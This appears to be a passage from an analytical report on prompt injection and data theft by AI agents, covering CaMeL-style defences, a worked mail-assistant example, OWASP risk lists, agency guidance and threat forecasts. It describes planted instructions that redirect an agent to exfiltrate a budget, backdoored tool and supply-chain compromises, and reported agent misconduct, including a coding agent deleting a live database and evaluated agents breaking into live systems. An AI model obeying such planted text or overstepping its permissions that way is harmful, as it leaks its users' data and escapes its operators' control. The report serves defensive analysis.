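Protecting each agent with CaMeL can still leave a team vulnerable, because an orchestrator can copy outside text into its instruction to another agent, which then treats that text as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other instructions and outside data separately. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on the professional benchmark by a further 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this was not a hard test for the newest models.

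An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect because it normally has to look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planning model write branches in advance for things that might appear, such as a cookie banner. About half of each plan consisted of branches the run never used. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks.

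A fake button could still steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan. Policies help less here than with email, because the position of a click doesn't show whether the click will open a menu or delete a file.

### One mail assistant under each defence

Suppose the project manager asks a mail assistant to read new messages about the roof, check the contractor's price against a private budget file and reply. In one message, a stranger instructs the assistant to send the budget to an outside address.

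| Defence | What it would block | What useful work the manager would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Most familiar instructions, but perhaps not a persuasive one | Little, apart from an occasional refusal |
| Filter | Messages that resemble known attacks | Some genuine requests, such as "send the signed form to our office" |
| Access to this project's files only | Theft of other projects' files, but not of the roofing budget | Comparisons with earlier roofs |
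| List of approved recipients | Sending the budget to the stranger | Replies to new suppliers until someone adds them |
| Rule of Two: approved senders only (B and C) | The stranger's message, before the model reads it | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Rule of Two: no private files (A and C) | Any theft of the budget | The price check |
| Rule of Two: a person approves each reply (A and B) | The theft, if the manager notices it | Unattended replies |
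| CaMeL with policies | Any added step, and any message to an address the policy rejects | Open-ended requests such as "do what the contractor asks" |

The contractor is harder to guard against than the stranger because he is an approved recipient, and his email might ask how much the company is willing to pay. CaMeL can tag the budget as readable only by staff, but a reply based on the price check also depends on the budget, so it gets the same tag. The policy blocks both a harmless "your price is too high" and a reply that reveals the exact figure, and the manager has to decide which one can be sent.

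For this job, having the assistant draft replies for the manager to approve probably loses the least usefulness, especially when combined with a limited list of recipients. This defence still relies on the manager reading the drafts. A company that handles hundreds of enquiries a day would lose most of the assistant's benefit.

### Is 95% a failing grade?

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. He has called both 95% and 99% failing grades in web security. Attackers look for the attacks that get through, and they can word an instruction in endless ways. If protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, he argues, attackers would quickly break into the systems that relied on it. He also objects to using one model to guard another, since both are probabilistic. He thinks people who combine tools themselves should avoid the lethal trifecta altogether.

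Developers compare the problem to fraud. OpenAI likens an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every one, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because of the model's training. For the rest, a second mechanism checks whether information from the conversation is about to reach a third party and, if so, blocks the transfer or asks the user. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", because both the agents and the attacks keep changing.

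How much layers help depends on whether they fail together. If a filter and a trained model each stop 95% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

But an email that reads like ordinary office work may fool both the filter and the model. If half of the attacks that pass the filter also fool the model, the share that gets past both is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times as high. A limit on recipients adds more protection than a second filter would, because persuasive wording doesn't get past it.

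OpenAI and Willison agree that filters alone are not enough and that designers should limit the damage an attack can do. They disagree about whether to offer an agent with all three parts of the trifecta when some of its protection is probabilistic. Willison's comparison with SQL injection is somewhat unfair, because programmers can fix that problem completely. Companies accept partial protection against spam and fraud because nothing better exists.

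The harm a single successful attack could do is a better test of a defence than the share of attacks it blocks. A company might accept a small risk that an assistant reveals one delivery date. If one attack could expose the whole personnel archive, a filter that stops 95% of attacks is weak justification for giving an assistant that reads incoming mail access to the archive. CaMeL and similar designs protect that kind of data better, provided that the assistant's work can follow a plan made in advance.

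### Where is protection thinnest?

| Trend | Defences that fit it best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Fixed plans, exit controls, a separate model that checks actions | False information that affects a permitted action |
| Persistent memory | Labels that record where a memory came from | Rules that apply to one session at a time |
| More connections | Least privilege, the Rule of Two, exit controls | Malicious tools and skills |
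| Agents working together | Separate channels for instructions and data | Agents that belong to another company |

Defences are weakest against components that the agent trusts from the start. According to Kolluri and colleagues, Prudentia, FIDES and CaMeL are not meant to stop poisoned tool descriptions, because all three assume that the tools are honest. A malicious skill may likewise be part of the agent's set-up before the planning model starts work, so the main protection is still checking skills before they are installed.

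Strict policies reduce the risk from a dishonest planning model, like the ones Zhang and Pei built. Garby and colleagues prove that in their design even a fully compromised model can't bypass the checks in trusted tools, as long as its plan doesn't endorse any outside data.

Accidental leaks also get little attention, although some of these designs could prevent them. One policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets an agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. That policy would have stopped the coding agents that Glow studied from posting screenshots publicly, whatever their reasons, but only if someone had first labelled the screenshots as internal.

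## Which weaknesses do researchers and security agencies expect to grow?

A company that connects an agent to its files today will probably still be running it in two years, so it needs some idea of which attacks are likely to become more common. Most published guidance ranks or describes existing weaknesses rather than predicting which will grow. The few sources that predict growth rarely include an amount or a date.

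### OWASP's list for agents

Nine of the ten classes in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, have a fairly direct link to data theft:

| Place | Class | How data could get out | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent a new objective | EchoLeak |
| 2 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe way | Amazon's assistant Q |
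| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much access | None |
| 4 | Supply chain | A third party's tool, model or other component is malicious | The GitHub MCP leak |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code, which can read files | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later sessions | Google's Gemini |
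| 7 | Insecure communication between agents | Someone intercepts or forges messages | None |
| 9 | Exploiting people's trust in agents | A person reveals data or approves a harmful action | None |
| 10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its task | Replit's coding agent |

The eighth class, cascading failures, covers faults that spread from agent to agent. These faults are more likely to cause an outage than a leak.

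OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, suppliers and organisations that use agents. A review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. Neither this press release nor the announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues explains how the contributors turned their opinions into a ranking, so a reader can't tell from them whether first and fourth place were close.

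The evidence for the classes is also uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a case for only six of the ten, although they write that these "are not theoretical risks". Researchers staged both EchoLeak and the GitHub leak as demonstrations. The GitHub leak could fit the first class equally well, because it began with a planted instruction.

Two people involved in the list have given reasons to expect these weaknesses to grow. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a January slide deck by the list's co-lead, calls MCP servers and distributed agents "the next frontier" for supply-chain risk. Standard protocols let an agent use strangers' tools and agents over the internet, but methods for identifying and trusting them are still immature. The slides make a similar argument about memory, which developers increasingly add to instead of retraining the model when they adapt an agent. This moves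 the risk of corruption from a controlled training process to a product in daily use.

Chris Hughes, a member of the review board, expects identity problems to get worse. He writes in his newsletter, Resilient Cyber, that companies have long struggled to manage people's accounts and permissions, and that agents will far outnumber people. He and Sotiropoulos both describe growing opportunities for theft. More agents with more connections give thieves more to attack, but thieves will also consider what else is easy to steal.

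### How the list fared in 2026

OWASP published a broader report on agent security in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while the new one ties vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of risk. This is weaker confirmation of the December list than it appears. Some of the cases date from 2025, and OWASP had already used one of them, in which Replit's agent deleted a live database, as an example. The categories are also so broad that almost any incident fits at least one, and OWASP links prompt injection to six of them.

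The actual losses of 2026 fit the third and fourth classes better than the first. Thieves copied customers' prompts at hosting companies, an outsider used an exposed credential to obtain prompts stored by Together AI, and some skills on ClawHub stole passwords. In March, an automated attack program stole the publishing credential for LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models. The program then released two versions with a backdoor, and these were available for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads but does not say how many victims there were.

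The June report also covers postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. A company that checked the server only when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

Goal hijacking ranks first. Researchers demonstrated many more of these attacks in 2026, including PleaseFix and ReLeak, but very few thefts were confirmed. Memory poisoning worked in tests, and Microsoft counted real attempts. The evidence for weaknesses in messages between agents still comes mostly from experiments such as OMNI-LEAK.

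OWASP may have ranked rogue agents too low. Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems during tests, and Cross (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's live systems in July. OWASP defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised, but no attacker had compromised the agents in either case.

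The list has no separate category for accidental leaks. The coding agents that posted internal screenshots closely fit the definition of tool misuse, because they used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within their permissions. But a security team that reads the list as a catalogue of attacks could easily overlook such leaks.

### When OWASP compared votes with incidents

OWASP also has an older list for applications in which a language model is a component rather than an actor. For the August 2026 edition, it compared practitioners' votes with recorded incidents for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Invicti, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

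Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That explanation may be right, but it is hard to test, because a high count would also have seemed to confirm the danger. If good defences explain the low count, products with weak defences should have many recorded attacks. Neither Invicti nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions such a comparison. The count may instead be low because these incidents are filed under other categories. The Spanish record, for example, classifies EchoLeak as command injection. Or practitioners may overestimate the threat. Prompt injection would have lost first place if OWASP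 had given the incidents enough weight.

The votes match the incidents much better on the next two entries. Sensitive information disclosure, which includes accidental leaks, stayed second. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. It covers harm from a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, like the calendar bot that could read everyone's appointments. In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Zenity's Michael Bargury advises companies to start with excessive agency by limiting what a fooled agent can reach.

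A risk's rank on the list shows only how it compares with the others. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop, even though OWASP widened the category to cover programs that automatically load outside content named in a model's answer. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent. EchoLeak used this automatic loading to get data out, and one of the ReLeak attacks did the same as recently as this autumn.

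### Six agencies advise caution

In May 2026, ASD’s ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other agencies: CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They divide the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
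- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking its permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it.
- **Structure:** errors and attacks spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an action.

Their main scenario involves a purchasing agent. To save effort, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent is deployed. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering any alerts, because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

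This scenario ends in fraud, but the same access would let the attacker read the contracts and email. In a second scenario, a compromised scheduling component leads to the theft of customers' account information. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, when it should recheck permissions for each request.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped. Read strictly, this advice rules out most of the agents that have leaked data in tests, including any assistant that reads a manager's mailbox. Following it would prevent much theft, but many companies already use agents more widely than the agencies recommend.

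The agencies expect accountability problems to increase as agents take on more roles and capabilities, and they warn that each new component gives attackers another way in. Both points are reasonable, but they are based on how agents are built and on hypothetical scenarios rather than incident counts, so they can't show how quickly the risk will grow.

### Gaps in the research

Chu's April survey of 116 papers looks for attacks that researchers have neglected. It sorts the papers by how long the attack takes and by which of seven layers of the system it targets: the model, its planning, memory, tool use, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. The first three time classes are attacks that happen within one call to the model, last for a session, or build up across sessions. The fourth covers attacks hidden in the model's training and harm that has no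 single malicious input.

Together these make 7 × 4 = 28 cells. Chu is most concerned about the six cells that combine the last three layers with the last two time classes. They contain 9 of the survey's 144 entries (one paper can have several entries), or 6.3%. If researchers had spread their attention evenly, the number would be about

144 × 6/28 ≈ 31.

Chu considers the threats in these cells the most severe. Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, and three of those seven have documented attacks.

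However, a gap in research doesn't necessarily mean that a type of attack will grow, since researchers may have ignored some attacks because they are difficult or unlikely to benefit attackers. The counts are also rough, because Chu sorted all the papers alone and left out most vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences. Gaps can also close quickly, as the new benchmarks for attacks across sessions show.

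### NIST's work since the summer

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Like the proof by Pant and colleagues, it is a reason to expect the problem to persist, but not a reason to expect more frequent attacks.

NIST has since turned to agent identity. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) continues the series in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

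NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers agents that break their limits when neither the operator nor an attacker has told them to. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. Two of the ten are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. If companies follow these two, reported incidents will probably rise even if agents behave no worse.

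On 9 November NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), in which Maia Hamin, Apostol Vassilev and three co-authors classify attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to NIST's bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. Comments close on 18 December. The draft's common terms would make it easier for researchers to compare counts of attacks from different sources.

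### Comparing the forecasts

| Weakness | Who expects growth | Grounds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Google | Agents are more valuable targets, and attackers' own agents make attacks cheaper | Attempts that stay level while the use of agents grows, in a count that includes email |
| Memory | Sotiropoulos | Developers adapt agents through memory instead of retraining | New products that reliably ignore planted memories in tests across sessions |
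| Tools and suppliers | Sotiropoulos; ASD’s ACSC and its partners | Agents can easily add outside components, and each one is a way in | A falling share of malicious skills when the same scanner checks the same marketplace |
| Identity and privilege | Hughes | Agents will outnumber people, whose access companies already manage badly | Fewer losses through stolen credentials as more agents get narrow, short-lived access |
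| Messages between agents | Sotiropoulos | Agents from different organisations will work together | Tests in which attacks work just as well without the link between agents |
| Accidental disclosure | No explicit forecast, but NIST, NSA and CISA are preparing for uninstructed actions | Agents have more autonomy and wider permissions | Fewer leaks per thousand tasks as models improve |

Criminals' behaviour gives Google's expectation some support. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools to target agents, as Proofpoint had found in July. The expectations about suppliers and credentials have the most support, because losses involving each have already happened, and the expectation about messages between agents has the least.

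These sources are less independent than they look. Vassilev sat on OWASP's review board, praised the December list in its press release and co-wrote NIST's draft. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took part in OWASP's consultation and co-wrote the six-agency guidance, which recommends OWASP's work for assessing threats. Their agreement may be partly due to the same people and organisations contributing to more than one of them.

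A proper survey of what experts expect does not seem to exist yet. The closest from recent months is an October survey of 501 American IT and security staff by IRONSCALES, a company that sells email security. According to Cross, it found that most companies using agents had already had a security incident involving one. This finding is about past incidents rather than expected ones, and without a definition of "incident" it could include anything from a blocked email to a stolen database.

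### Is the danger overstated?

Many of the people forecasting these threats sell protection against them. The security companies F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo became sponsors of OWASP's AI security project in September. HUMAN, another security company, used its endorsement of the December list to promote its product for governing agents. Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, was on the review board. Their findings can still be right, and Perplexity fixed the flaw that Zenity reported in Comet. But vendors gain more from a forecast that overstates a threat than from one that understates it. Government agencies have a milder bias in the same direction, because people blame them more for missed threats than for false alarms.

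A sceptic could doubt these forecasts mostly on evidence that the forecasters accept. Researchers have been demonstrating this kind of theft since 2023, yet prompt injection rarely appears in OWASP's incident data and few victims are known. Newer models resist familiar attacks better, and criminals have easier ways to steal. On this view, the forecasters wrongly assume that thieves will find an attack worthwhile because skilled researchers can carry it out.

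This case is fairly convincing for elaborate attacks, such as passing a planted instruction through several agents. It is much weaker for exposed credentials, excessive permissions and careless suppliers. Falling success rates may not be enough to reduce theft either, because the number of thefts also depends on how many agents there are and how often attackers try:

thefts = agents within reach × attempts per agent × success rate

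As an invented example, if better models halved attacks' success rate while the number of agents tripled and attackers targeted each agent twice as often, thefts would triple (3 × 2 × ½ = 3). Researchers have carefully measured only the success rate, so neither the forecasters nor the sceptics can yet say whether thefts will rise or fall.
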